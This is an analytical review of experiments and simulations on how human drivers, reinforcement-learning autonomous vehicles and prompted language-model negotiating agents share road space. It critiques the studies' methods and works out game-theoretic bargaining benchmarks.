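Repeated meetings and a financial incentive alone rarely led drivers to take turns. In manual cars without messages, one driver gave way to the other in about a third of rounds, but the other seldom returned the favour, and 10.7% of rounds ended in a crash. Letting drivers send two stock phrases raised turn-taking to about a quarter of rounds. These percentages are less precise than 150 rounds might suggest, because rounds played by the same pair are not independent. The 5.3% turn-taking rate in manual cars without messages represents eight rounds, which could come from only one or two pairs.

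To take turns, one driver had to swerve early and slowly enough for the other to notice and use the free road, and the other then had to give way in the next round. Messages helped mainly with the second step. Autobraking helped with the first, because it slowed the cars and gave the drivers time to judge what the other would do. When pairs could not send messages, autobraking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%.

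### Why autosteering ended turn-taking

Autosteering removed the threat of a head-on crash. If an automatic swerve costs each driver $0.30 in the example, two drivers who both go straight now earn $0.70 each instead of nothing. Going straight is then the better choice whatever the other driver does. The players accordingly approached faster, and in at least 96% of cases they had not swerved by the time the warning came. Drivers who could send messages did so 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% in manual cars, and often the other car had already passed.

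Shirado and colleagues call the changed game a prisoner's dilemma, but it differs from the one described earlier. In the example, two drivers who both go straight earn more than two who both swerve, but less than the $0.80 each they would average by taking turns.

Changed payoffs may not fully explain why people took turns less often. In cars with both systems, the automatic stop and the slow automatic swerve took more time than swerving by hand, so taking turns still gave the highest payoff. Yet pairs that could send messages took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual cars. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a machine prevents the crash, people stop seeing a problem they have to solve together. The evidence for this comes from the pairs that could send messages, since pairs that couldn't took turns in 5.3% of rounds in both kinds of car.

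In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs had autosteering for five rounds and then lost it. They did not give way significantly more often afterwards, even though they could crash again. Pairs that gained autosteering halfway through adjusted quickly. Five rounds are too few to show how long the habit would last.

A later experiment suggests that the collapse does not depend on physical cars. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism in a Coordination Experiment* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 240 people in 120 pairs. No pair with autosteering took turns in either setting. The robot-car results nearly match those of 2023, so the new evidence comes mostly from the 60 virtual pairs. In virtual cars without autosteering, turn-taking reached 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% with them, so messages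 mattered much less than in the robot cars.

### Reciprocity and collective rationality

When drivers could send messages, self-interested players with autosteering earned an average of $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 in manual cars, despite the loss of turn-taking and without any other reciprocity. They even earned more than the manual drivers who managed to take turns. Autosteering may still have fallen short of collective rationality in the traffic sense, because two cars that both swerve leave part of the road unused and might have done better by taking turns.

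Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. This description is loose because the experimenters assigned the cars at random, so nobody chose to pay. In the survey after the game, players were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned. This is better evidence that people value being given way to.

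Random assignment lets the experiment identify causes, which the highway recordings cannot do. On Interstate 80, density, lane changing and speed varied together. In the laboratory, pairs differed systematically only in their cars and their ability to communicate, so differences between groups can be attributed to those two factors. The experimenters also saw crashes and missed opportunities directly, while Chen and colleagues had to compare real traffic with a computed alternative.

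But the laboratory drivers met the same person ten times and could repay a favour, while a highway driver who makes room for a stranger will probably never meet them again. The two cars in the experiment could also share their single lane only by taking turns, whereas the traffic model concerns many vehicles dividing a road's width at the same moment. Recordings of real traffic can show whether strangers sort themselves this way, if researchers measure the vehicles' positions as well as their speeds.

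## Autonomous vehicles trained by reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues used a simulator to test whether autonomous vehicles that learn to pursue their own speed end up sharing a road in an orderly way. The simulator records every vehicle's position and speed, and researchers can rerun the same road with different behaviour. The workshop version of the paper, *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, written for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, presents the result as "initial evidence" that cooperation can emerge without system-level incentives or payments between agents.

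### The ring road

The simulated road is a 1,000-metre ring with three lanes, built in SUMO, an open-source program that models each vehicle separately. Chen and colleagues ran it at four densities (about 15, 25, 34 and 43 vehicles per kilometre of lane), with AVs making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The twelve scenarios have about 47 to 130 vehicles. They left out full congestion, where they expect fully mixed traffic to be the efficient equilibrium.

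The AVs learn only when to change lane. A standard car-following formula sets the speed of every vehicle, using the headways given at the start (1 second between AVs, 1.25 for an AV behind an HV, 1.5 for an HV). HVs change lanes according to LC2013, a rule built into SUMO. An AV receives the position, speed, lane and type of each vehicle within 100 metres, then moves left, moves right or stays. Its reward at each step is

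R = w₁ × own speed − w₂ × (1 if it changes lane, otherwise 0)

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. Training took 2,000 episodes per scenario, and the rewards levelled off after about 1,500. Chen and colleagues then ran each trained network ten times, for 20 minutes of simulated time, with new random seeds. In the baseline, the AVs keep the same headways but change lanes by LC2013, as the HVs do. Any difference between the two conditions therefore starts with the AVs' lane choices.

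As in the game-theoretic model, these headways give an AV a selfish reason to stay among other AVs. With 20 metres of road per vehicle, an AV can travel at 72 km/h behind another AV but only 58 km/h behind an HV.

### Speeds and flow

Chen and colleagues count a scenario as Pareto efficient if neither human-driven nor autonomous vehicles are slower on average than in the baseline, within a tolerance. Human-driven vehicles meet this criterion in all twelve scenarios with a tolerance of 1%, a loss of at most 0.24 km/h. For autonomous vehicles to do so, the tolerance must be 4%, a loss of up to 2.4 km/h. They attribute these losses to the slight disturbance that learned control causes in a closed ring, and consider them an acceptable trade-off.

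This test is weaker than Pareto efficiency. A scenario passes if neither population loses, even if both could still gain, so traffic identical to the baseline would pass with zero tolerance. With the tolerance, a scenario could pass with both populations slightly slower than before. Oddly, the AVs need more tolerance than the HVs, even though only the AVs trained, and they trained for speed.

The highest flow on the ring rose in all three mixes, which is better evidence of a benefit. We can use the assumed headways to estimate roughly how much of that rise sorting could explain. With equal numbers of AVs and HVs in random order, the average headway is 1.3125 seconds, so each lane could carry at most 2,743 vehicles an hour. Complete separation would cut the average headway to 1.25 seconds and raise the limit to 2,880.

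| AVs | Limit in random order | Limit when separated | Largest gain from sorting | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,532 | 2,618 | 86 | 90 |
| 50% | 2,743 | 2,880 | 137 | 130 |
| 75% | 3,072 | 3,200 | 128 | 98 |

*(Vehicles per hour per lane.)*

The reported gains are close to the limits calculated for complete separation, although the vehicles separated only partly. Those limits are also generous, because the table ignores vehicle length, while the car-following formula measures headway from bumper to bumper. Shorter headways are therefore probably not the only source of the gains. AVs in the simulation have top speeds of 76 to 108 km/h and HVs of 63 to 90 km/h, so an AV can also avoid slower traffic by leaving the HVs' lane, which requires no type sensitivity.

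Chen and colleagues averaged flow over 250-metre stretches and 8-second periods, which may also have raised the maximum. If AVs bunch together, some of these windows contain mostly AVs and carry more traffic than the ring as a whole, so the highest reading can rise while the average stays the same. In a window that covers all three lanes, one extra vehicle at 72 km/h adds 96 vehicles per hour per lane to the measured flow, about as much as the reported gains.

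To estimate who benefited, the researchers fitted their game-theoretic model to the simulated speeds, as they had for cars and trucks. The best fit gives HVs 64.84% of the cooperation surplus and AVs 35.16%. In the worked example above, individual drivers could sustain only divisions that gave HVs at least half, as this one does. But the fit is loose, with average errors of 3.5 for HVs and 2.7 for AVs, presumably in miles per hour like the study's other speeds. By comparison, the largest loss that the tolerance has to cover is 1.5 miles per hour.

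Chen and colleagues suggest that AVs take less because their passengers already enjoy free time and a less stressful journey. That cannot explain the simulation, where the AVs' reward includes only speed and lane changes. A more likely reason is that AVs are penalized for changing lanes and HVs aren't, which leaves HVs freer to move into open space.

### How the vehicles sorted themselves

With learned control, AVs changed lanes less often than in the baseline, and HVs more often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a run at 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane and 75% AVs. At first, both types were spread evenly over the lanes. After 451 seconds, AVs had begun to gather in the middle and left lanes, and more HVs had moved to the right. By the end of the run, at 1,200 seconds, AVs and HVs mostly kept to separate lanes and shared the middle one, where the AVs drove in platoons apart from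 the HVs.

In the proposed mechanism, the penalty first makes AVs change lanes less, which disturbs the traffic less and makes it easier for other vehicles to change lanes. The reward for speed then leads AVs to form platoons and hold the lanes they prefer. HVs move around them in search of a better lane, and their new positions affect what the AVs do next. Whether this loop leads to orderly traffic depends on how both sides respond.

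SUMO's keep-right rule may explain part of the sorting. By default, LC2013 makes vehicles return to the right-hand lane when they are not overtaking. In the baseline, all vehicles follow this rule. Once the AVs stop following it and the HVs continue to, the HVs will drift to the right of the AVs whether or not any vehicle benefits. A run with the rule switched off would show how much of the pattern depends on it.

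Chen and colleagues measured organisation with a score that combines platooning and separation. The platooning part, B, is the number of AVs in platoons minus the number of platoons, all divided by the total number of AVs. If six of ten AVs travel in two platoons, B = (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Subtracting the number of platoons excludes each platoon's leader, which gains little from platooning, and gives many small platoons a lower score than a few large ones.

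The separation part is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let pᵢ be the fraction of all AVs that are in lane i, and qᵢ the fraction of all HVs there. The distance can be written as

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

H is 0 if AVs and HVs are spread over the lanes in the same proportions and 1 if they share no lane. Suppose 64% of the AVs are in the left lane and 36% in the middle, while 64% of the HVs are in the right lane and 36% in the middle. Only the middle lane contributes to the sum, with √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.36, so H = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

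Measuring by lane alone would miss separation along the road, such as a platoon of AVs followed by a group of HVs. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each lane into ten 100-metre cells and applied the same formula to all 30 cells. The full score is 0.5B + H. With so many cells, even random traffic scores well above zero. In the quietest scenario with 25% AVs, the AVs can occupy at most about 12 of the 30 cells because there are only about 12 of them, and random placement gives an H of roughly 0.7. The researchers avoid most of this problem by reporting the difference from the baseline.

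That difference was generally positive and grew over time in eleven of the twelve scenarios. The exception was the lowest density with 25% AVs, where vehicles have enough room to drive fast without being organised. Across the simulated traffic states, the improvement in organisation correlated at 0.53 with the surplus that the game-theoretic model predicts, so one variable accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other.

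The correlation supports the idea that vehicles organise more where the model predicts a larger gain. It is weaker evidence that organisation produces the gain, because the surplus is predicted from the densities rather than measured as an increase in speed. Organisation and surplus also both tend to be larger in denser traffic, so density could explain some of the correlation. Comparing states with the same density and AV proportion would remove that influence.

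### How self-interested the AVs are

Chen and colleagues say that their reward also takes account of "the external impacts of lane changes on the surrounding traffic". So the lane-change penalty is partly meant to benefit other drivers, although the formula doesn't measure how they are doing. The penalty is also central to the proposed mechanism because it makes the AVs stay in lane.

A selfish vehicle might avoid lane changes because they carry some risk and are uncomfortable for passengers. A penalty that reflected only that risk and discomfort would be part of the vehicle's own interest. The study does not give the two weights or include a run without the penalty, so it does not show whether rewarding speed alone would produce the same order.

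All the AVs also share one neural network, which saves computation. Chen and colleagues assume that a single company owns them. They describe the training as decentralised because each AV responds to its own surroundings and reward, with no outside coordination. But every AV's experience goes into one memory, and each update to the network changes the behaviour of all of them.

Sharing a network gives the AVs a common convention. If training makes the network choose the left lane more often, all the AVs do so at once and gather there. Separately trained AVs might settle on different lanes, or one might learn to exploit the orderly behaviour of the rest. Sharing a network does not make the AVs altruistic, because the learning rule still credits each action only with the reward of the vehicle that took it.

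Driving policies trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, can come to depend on familiar partners. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, among other failures. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its policies alongside others from separate training runs, and against recorded human drivers who did not react to them. The gains held in both tests, so self-play does not always cause this dependence. The AVs on the ring road had some protection against it because a quarter to three quarters of the vehicles around them followed LC2013.

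For future work, Chen and colleagues propose federated learning, in which each AV trains on its own data and shares only its network parameters. This would protect the owners' privacy, but the vehicles would normally still end up with a common model. They also propose studying several classes of AV from different manufacturers, which addresses the objection directly.

### Whether the outcome is an equilibrium

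The study infers equilibrium from steady traffic. Chen and colleagues rescale speeds and spacings so that each averages 1, then require the variation in speed to stay below 0.2 and the variation in spacing below 0.35 for at least 20 seconds. They call this a relaxed criterion because vehicles keep changing lanes afterwards. In the run described above, traffic met the criterion at 451 seconds, long before the two types had finished separating.

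Traffic can move at a steady speed even when drivers could gain by acting differently, as when every driver in a slow queue behind a lorry would gain by overtaking. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an approximate Nash equilibrium as one in which no vehicle can improve its result by more than a small amount ε by changing only its own behaviour. The paper notes that reinforcement learning with many agents generally comes with no guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium in large games of this kind. Researchers could test for an approximate equilibrium on the ring road by fixing the behaviour of every vehicle except one AV, training that AV further and measuring how much its reward rises.

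The baseline already provides a cruder test. In the game between two populations, the AVs deviate alone if they all change their behaviour while the HVs keep theirs. Switching from the learned policy back to LC2013 is one such deviation, and the baseline shows its result. The AVs would therefore travel faster by switching back in any scenario where they are slower than in the baseline. Since the AVs need a tolerance of 4%, there must be at least one such scenario, unless the difference is noise. That scenario is not an equilibrium when payoffs are measured by speed.

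The AVs may be maximising their reward, which includes the penalty, by accepting a slightly lower speed to avoid changing lanes. If so, the outcome might be an equilibrium in rewards, and the researchers should also compare rewards when they judge whether the AVs are better off. The HVs cannot choose a strategy because LC2013 is fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing it with lane-changing behaviour learned from recordings of human drivers.

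### Rewards that include other drivers

Much of the earlier work on AVs instead made concern for others part of the reward. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), AVs learn to help a vehicle join a motorway from a ramp. The study sets the AVs' level of altruism using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight people give to others' outcomes. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports fewer crashes and failed merges when AVs give up some of their own reward to let a merging vehicle in.

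Yi and Wei found that altruistic AVs can slow traffic. Learning adds another difficulty, because an AV has to discover which of its actions help. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers choosing among three routes in the Hungarian town of Csömör. They replaced 377 drivers with AVs, each with its own neural network, and compared six rewards. The table shows four of these rewards, and positive numbers mean shorter travel times.

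| AVs' goal | AVs | HVs | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Half own, half everybody's | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Everybody's travel time | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Longest travel time for HVs | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The AVs trained to shorten everybody's journey slowed traffic overall, which means they failed to learn their task. One car's choice of route hardly affects the average travel time around it, so the reward gives that car little information about whether it chose well. Selfish AVs have an easier task because their own travel time depends directly on their route.

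A more precise reward avoids this difficulty. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, calculated each AV's marginal cost, the total time it adds to everybody else's journeys. They did so by running each simulated day again with that AV removed. The reward is

r = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost)

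where β sets how much the AV cares about others. If an AV's journey takes 10 minutes and costs other drivers 5 minutes in total, then with β = 0.1 its reward is −10.5.

Psarou and colleagues tested this on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of which were AVs that learned independently. They measured how travel time changed from the period before the AVs arrived. The rows below differ in which AVs had the social term, with β = 0.1.

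| AVs with the social term | HVs | AVs with the term | Selfish AVs | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | – | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | – | +0.88% |
| The 10% with most influence on traffic | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% | +0.61% |
| A random 10% | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% | +0.54% |

A little concern for others cut the HVs' losses by about a third, but the remaining losses mean the outcome still falls short of collective rationality. Psarou and colleagues report that the AVs also did better, but by only 0.05 percentage points, far less than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.7 points). They did, however, find a gain for the AVs in a second town too. Raising β to 0.2 reduced the HVs' losses by only another 0.1 points and worsened the AVs' results by 1.3 points.

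In the last two rows, AVs with the social term did worse than the selfish AVs around them, by 0.3 points when the researchers picked them at random and by more than 4 points when they picked the most influential ones. A self-interested owner who was free to choose would therefore have reason to switch the term off. A company that runs the whole fleet can impose the term and spread the loss across its vehicles, but separate owners would need some incentive or rule to keep it on.

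In both of these routing studies, selfish AVs gained by making HVs worse off, while on the ring road HVs lost almost nothing. As with the routing games described earlier, this difference may be due more to the task than to the reward. AVs take capacity from others when they crowd onto the best routes, but free some when they follow one another closely.

*Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to lane sharing. It simulates the lane choices of individual vehicles at the kind of motorway weaving section that Wang and colleagues modelled. Each AV minimises cos θ × its own delay + sin θ × the delay it adds to the whole section, where θ is its altruism angle. At 0° the AV is selfish, and at 90° it considers only the delay it adds to the whole section.

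The analysis also covers AVs with different angles, as different manufacturers might produce. A varied fleet has roughly the same effect as a slightly smaller uniform one. If half of the traffic is autonomous, with half of the AVs at 30° and the rest at 60°, lane use settles where it would if 49% of traffic were AVs at 45°. With the more extreme angles of 0° and 90°, the equivalent proportion is 41%. Moderate differences between manufacturers have little effect on total delay, but more of it falls on the more altruistic vehicles.

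### Several companies on one road

Competition between companies could disrupt the order that a single fleet maintains. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated 200 drivers who travel daily by one of two identical routes. Each day, a driver either chooses a route alone or lets one of two companies choose it. Each company tries to attract as many customers as possible.

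Total travel time is lowest when half the vehicles take each route. But a company can win customers by sending most of its vehicles down one route, picked at random each morning, and putting its least loyal customers on the emptier one. Independent drivers then cannot predict which route will be fast, and some join the company to escape the uncertainty. Average travel times rise, and a rival that uses the efficient split becomes less competitive. Jamróz and colleagues found that the efficient split became competitive again when about half of a company's payment depended on average travel time across the whole system. They wrote the companies' strategies by hand, so the study does not show that learning fleets would learn this strategy themselves.

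In two other studies, companies compete for passengers instead of road space. Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, trained two operators of driverless taxis at the same time. The competing operators charged less than a monopoly and positioned their vehicles differently. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) analyses a game in which one company places its taxis first and a rival responds. In this game, every rider one company wins is lost to the other, whereas both sides can gain when dividing a road.

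Hu and colleagues study AVs that do share road space, including when changing lanes and overtaking, and that differ in their goals and in how strongly they respond to one another. Their method finds an approximate equilibrium by minimising a single function built from all the vehicles' goals, then trains a separate policy for each vehicle to reach it. If every pair of vehicles affects each other equally, the total cost at the equilibrium is at most twice the lowest possible. This guarantee can weaken as the effects become more unequal, as they are when an AV needs extra room behind an HV but the HV treats every vehicle ahead of it alike. Training also relies on a common calculation, which rival manufacturers would have to agree to share.

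## How the language-model bargaining experiment works, and what rational agents would do in it

Zhou and colleagues replaced each of the two players in the game-theoretic model with a language-model agent. They use the agents to model the decisions of whole populations, and do not suggest that vehicles would negotiate in words while driving.

Both agents run on Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google language model with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop workstation. The October and November papers describe the same design, include the same two dialogues and report matching agreement rates. They almost certainly analyse the same set of negotiations, so the second paper is not an independent replication of the first.

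### Five rounds of claims

Each negotiation starts from a traffic state, given by the density of each population on a scale from 0 to 1. Each density takes one of the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the two may not add up to more than 1, which leaves 45 states. A random draw decides which agent speaks first, and the order stays the same for up to five rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The first agent records a private target, the road share it wants, with a private note explaining its thinking. It then makes a public claim, with a message to its opponent.
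2. The second agent reads the claim and the message, and does the same.
3. The program adds up the two public claims. If they come to 1 or less, the negotiation ends and each population receives what its agent claimed. Otherwise the next round begins.

The second agent can accept an offer only by claiming no more road than the first has left over. If it claims less, nobody gets the remaining road. The private target does not affect the outcome.

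If the claims are still incompatible after the fifth round, the program imposes the fallback allocation, which divides the road in proportion to density. At densities of 0.6 for AVs and 0.3 for HVs, the AVs would get two thirds of the road and the HVs one third. Four rounds of delay at a discount factor of 0.9 multiply the value of these shares by 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, reducing it to 0.437 for the AVs and 0.219 for the HVs.

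In half of the negotiations, both agents also read a short text explaining that speed falls as density rises, that faster vehicles need more space, and that HVs typically need more road than the same number of AVs. The text gives no numbers. It also leaves out type sensitivity, so the agents never learn that separating the two kinds of vehicle could free road space for both.

The AVs' agent and the HVs' agent can each be aggressive or fair, which gives four pairings of goals. Zhou and colleagues ran each pairing with the traffic text on and off in 45 states, with three repetitions, for a total of 4 × 2 × 45 × 3 = 1,080 negotiations. They started a fresh pair of agents each time, so no agent could learn from earlier negotiations or build a reputation.

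### Goals in words

The November paper sets up the bargaining "without imposing the original traffic-speed payoff structure" of the game-theoretic model. Instead, a persona and a goal in the prompt define each agent's objectives, but only implicitly. Which of two outcomes an agent prefers depends on how the model interprets the prompt, whereas in the earlier studies a player's preference could be calculated.

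The aggressive goal is to get as much road share as possible. The discount factor appears elsewhere in the instructions, so an agent could reasonably interpret its goal in two ways. It could take the goal literally and count only the share, so that it loses nothing by waiting, or it could also apply the discount factor and want to settle early.

The fair goal is to reach a division that is "fair to both" populations, which leaves even more open. At densities of 0.6 and 0.3, a fair division could mean any of these:

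| Idea of fairness | AVs | HVs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| In proportion to density | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| In proportion to the space needed (1 second per AV, 1.5 per HV) | 0.571 | 0.429 |

Two fair agents can fail to agree if they define fairness differently. If the AVs' agent judges fairness by density and the HVs' agent by need, their claims add up to 1.095 of the road, more than there is to share. If they swap definitions, the claims add up to 0.905, and the agents agree at once but leave almost a tenth of the road unused.

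The aggressive persona also combines self-interest, which is about what an agent wants, with aggression, which is about how it tries to get it. It describes the population as "self-interested, assertive, and willing to bargain aggressively". A purely self-interested agent would calmly give way whenever it stood to lose more than it could gain by holding out. The instructions discourage giving way by telling each agent to keep its decisions consistent with its persona throughout. The fair persona reverses both traits, since it values fairness and is "generally less aggressive". When two aggressive agents fail to agree, the experiment therefore cannot show whether self-interest or aggression was responsible. Adding a condition that told agents to maximise their discounted share, and said nothing about their manner, would help to separate the two.

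The wording also varies between pairings. When only the HVs' agent is fair, the AVs' agent is told to take road space "even if this harms" HVs. When only the AVs' agent is fair, the HVs' agent gets milder wording that mentions reducing the other side's road share. The agents agreed more often in the second case. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the population role, but the harsher wording could account for part of it.

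### What the agents know about each other

Both agents know the two densities, the rules, the discount factor, the fallback and everything either has said publicly. Neither sees the other's private targets and notes. Each agent's prompt gives its own persona and goal but not the other's, so an aggressive agent has to guess from its opponent's claims and messages whether the opponent is aggressive or fair.

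An agent's private target is a number it chooses again each round, and it doesn't commit the agent to anything. Economists usually use "private information" to mean a fact that exists before the bargaining starts, such as a seller's lowest acceptable price, so the targets don't count as private information in that sense. The opponent's hidden goal matters more, because it affects which claims the opponent will accept.

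### What self-interested agents would do

If both agents care only about their own population's discounted share, and each knows this about the other, their choices can be found by backward induction, which means solving the last round first and working back to the beginning. Zhou and colleagues do not do this calculation. The leader is the agent that speaks first, and the follower is the other. The densities are assumed to be equal, so the fallback gives each population half of the road.

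In the fifth round, the follower receives half of the road if the negotiation fails, so it settles only if the leader leaves it at least half. In the fourth round, both agents know that the follower can get half by waiting one more round, and that this is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 now. The leader can therefore claim 0.55, and the follower will accept the other 0.45. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

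| Round | Least the follower will accept | Most the leader can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.636 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.672 |

The leader prefers to settle in the first round because waiting would shrink what it can claim. Rational agents therefore agree immediately and divide all of the road, with 0.672 going to the leader and 0.328 to the follower. Whatever the densities, the follower receives 0.6561 times its fallback share and the leader receives the rest.

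The leader does so well because the order never changes. When the follower speaks, the leader's claim for that round is already fixed, so the follower can only take the remainder or wait. The follower's own claim doesn't constrain the leader, who can ignore it in the next round. The leader therefore keeps everything the two save by not waiting, which is 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 0.344 of the road. In Rubinstein's game, where the players take turns proposing, the same discount factor gives the first proposer only 53%. If the two road agents took turns leading over five rounds, they would split the road 0.509 to 0.491.

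| AV density, HV density | AVs' proportional share | AVs' share if they lead | AVs' share if HVs lead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.131 | 0.303 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.778 | 0.854 | 0.510 | 0.682 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.590 | 0.762 |

At any density, a population gains 0.344 of the road when its agent speaks first instead of second. Comparing results by speaking order would be the most direct test of this benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues do not report them that way, although they recorded which agent spoke first. The last column gives a second prediction, that averaged over both orders, the sparser population gets more than its proportional share and the denser one less, even though neither agent is generous.

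Besides immediate agreement, the game has another Nash equilibrium. As in the one-shot game, both agents can claim the whole road whatever happens, which here leads to the fallback. Backward induction rules this out because the follower would be acting against its own interest if the leader unexpectedly left it 0.35 in the first round. It would do better to take that share than to keep claiming everything. Backward induction can't rule out the equilibrium in the one-shot game, because both players there bid at the same time.

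The benchmark depends on the agents applying the discount. If they take their goal literally and ignore the discount, the follower can hold out for its full fallback share in any round. The division is then proportional to density. It doesn't matter to these agents when they reach that division or whether the program imposes it, so five rounds of deadlock are not a mistake for them.

Even when both agents account for the discount, a follower facing the leader's best claim does equally well by accepting it or by refusing for all five rounds. A slight aversion to the claim is enough to make it refuse, and the leader then bears the loss. In one printed negotiation, at densities of 0.7 and 0.2, the AVs' agent opened with 0.85, almost exactly the benchmark, and the HVs' agent refused to settle for 0.15. The HVs lost 0.004 from the resulting deadlock, and the AVs lost 0.34. A prudent leader would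 therefore offer the follower somewhat more than the minimum.

### How much delay private information could justify

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the players know each other's preferences and agree immediately. Rational agents generally delay agreement only when at least one of them lacks some information.

A theorem appears to show that private information makes some inefficiency unavoidable. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller with one indivisible object and one potential buyer. Each knows only their own valuation, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if both must be willing to take part and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more. When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and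 1, the best procedure allows a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, which prevents about 44% of the sales that would have benefited both.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the road experiment, because the road is divisible, no money changes hands, and valuations aren't hidden if both agents simply want road. More importantly, a buyer and a seller may not know whether a sale is worthwhile, whereas the road agents know from the start that an early settlement can benefit both. A rule imposing the proportional division in the first round would be efficient without requiring any information from the agents, and both populations would be better off than with the same division four rounds later. The theorem would be more relevant if each population's minimum road share were known only to itself, because neither could then be sure there was a surplus to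 divide.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) matches the hidden personas better. It separates uncertainty about valuations from uncertainty about an opponent's posture. In its model, each bargainer may be an obstinate type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational bargainer can profit by pretending to be obstinate. If both bargainers do this, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

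Suppose both demand the same share α, which is more than half, and value falls at rate r while they wait. By the formula in Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, each then gives in at the rate

λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1)

The numerator is what a bargainer loses by waiting, as the opponent's offer of 1 − α falls in value. The denominator is what it gains if the opponent concedes first. When the opponent concedes at rate λ, the expected gain from waiting equals the loss, so a rational bargainer is willing to do either. A discount factor of 0.9 per round corresponds to r = 0.105. If both bargainers demand 0.6 of the road, λ is 0.21, or roughly a one-in-five chance of conceding in each round. If each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, the contest can last ln(1/0.05)/0.21, or about 14 rounds. A rational bargainer's expected payoff is 0.4, the same as it would get by conceding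 immediately.

When bargainers can choose from a wide range of demands to imitate, moderate demands are stronger, and Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as truly obstinate bargainers become rare. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that participants imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

Abreu and Gul's game has no deadline. The game in *Building reputation at the edge of the cliff* is closer to the road experiment because its players repeatedly revise their actions over a limited time. When both sides can build a reputation for toughness, substantial delay is inevitable and the outcome may be inefficient. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) uses the same kind of imitation to explain why so many deals come just before a deadline. Its bargainers are unsure when the deadline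 will arrive, while the road agents know that the fifth round is the last.

The road game can be solved exactly in a simple case where densities are equal, both agents know the leader is rational, and the follower may be a stubborn agent that never settles for less than half. If the leader puts the chance of a stubborn follower above 50%, it immediately leaves the follower half of the road and the negotiation ends. If it puts the chance below about 4%, it still opens by claiming 0.672 of the road. A rational follower sometimes refuses this to look stubborn, and the leader's claim then falls round by round to 0.636, 0.595, 0.55 and 0.5.

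Even a small chance that the follower is stubborn delays some agreements. With a 1% chance, about 10% of negotiations go beyond the first round, and with a 3% chance, about 29% do. Pretending to be stubborn only delays agreement here, because a follower that isn't really stubborn gives in before the fifth round. Negotiations therefore still end in agreement before then 99% of the time with a 1% chance of stubbornness, and 97% of the time with a 3% chance.

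The fallback also limits what stubbornness can achieve. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that outside options can cancel the effect of obstinacy. If a bargainer would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, rational parties reveal that they are rational as soon as possible. The paper reaches a similar conclusion for options that, like the fallback, become available only later. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) also finds that bargaining ends quickly when commitment to a fixed price is very rare, with the buyer either accepting or leaving at once.

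On a road with equal densities, the prospect of the fallback is worth 0.328 in the first round, so no rational opponent accepts a demand above 0.672. By the fourth round, this limit falls to 0.55. An agent that still demands 0.6 can then no longer win by waiting, and a rational opponent will let the negotiation fail. The fallback therefore removes much of the reward for pretending to be stubborn, but it can't prevent deadlock when an agent really is stubborn.

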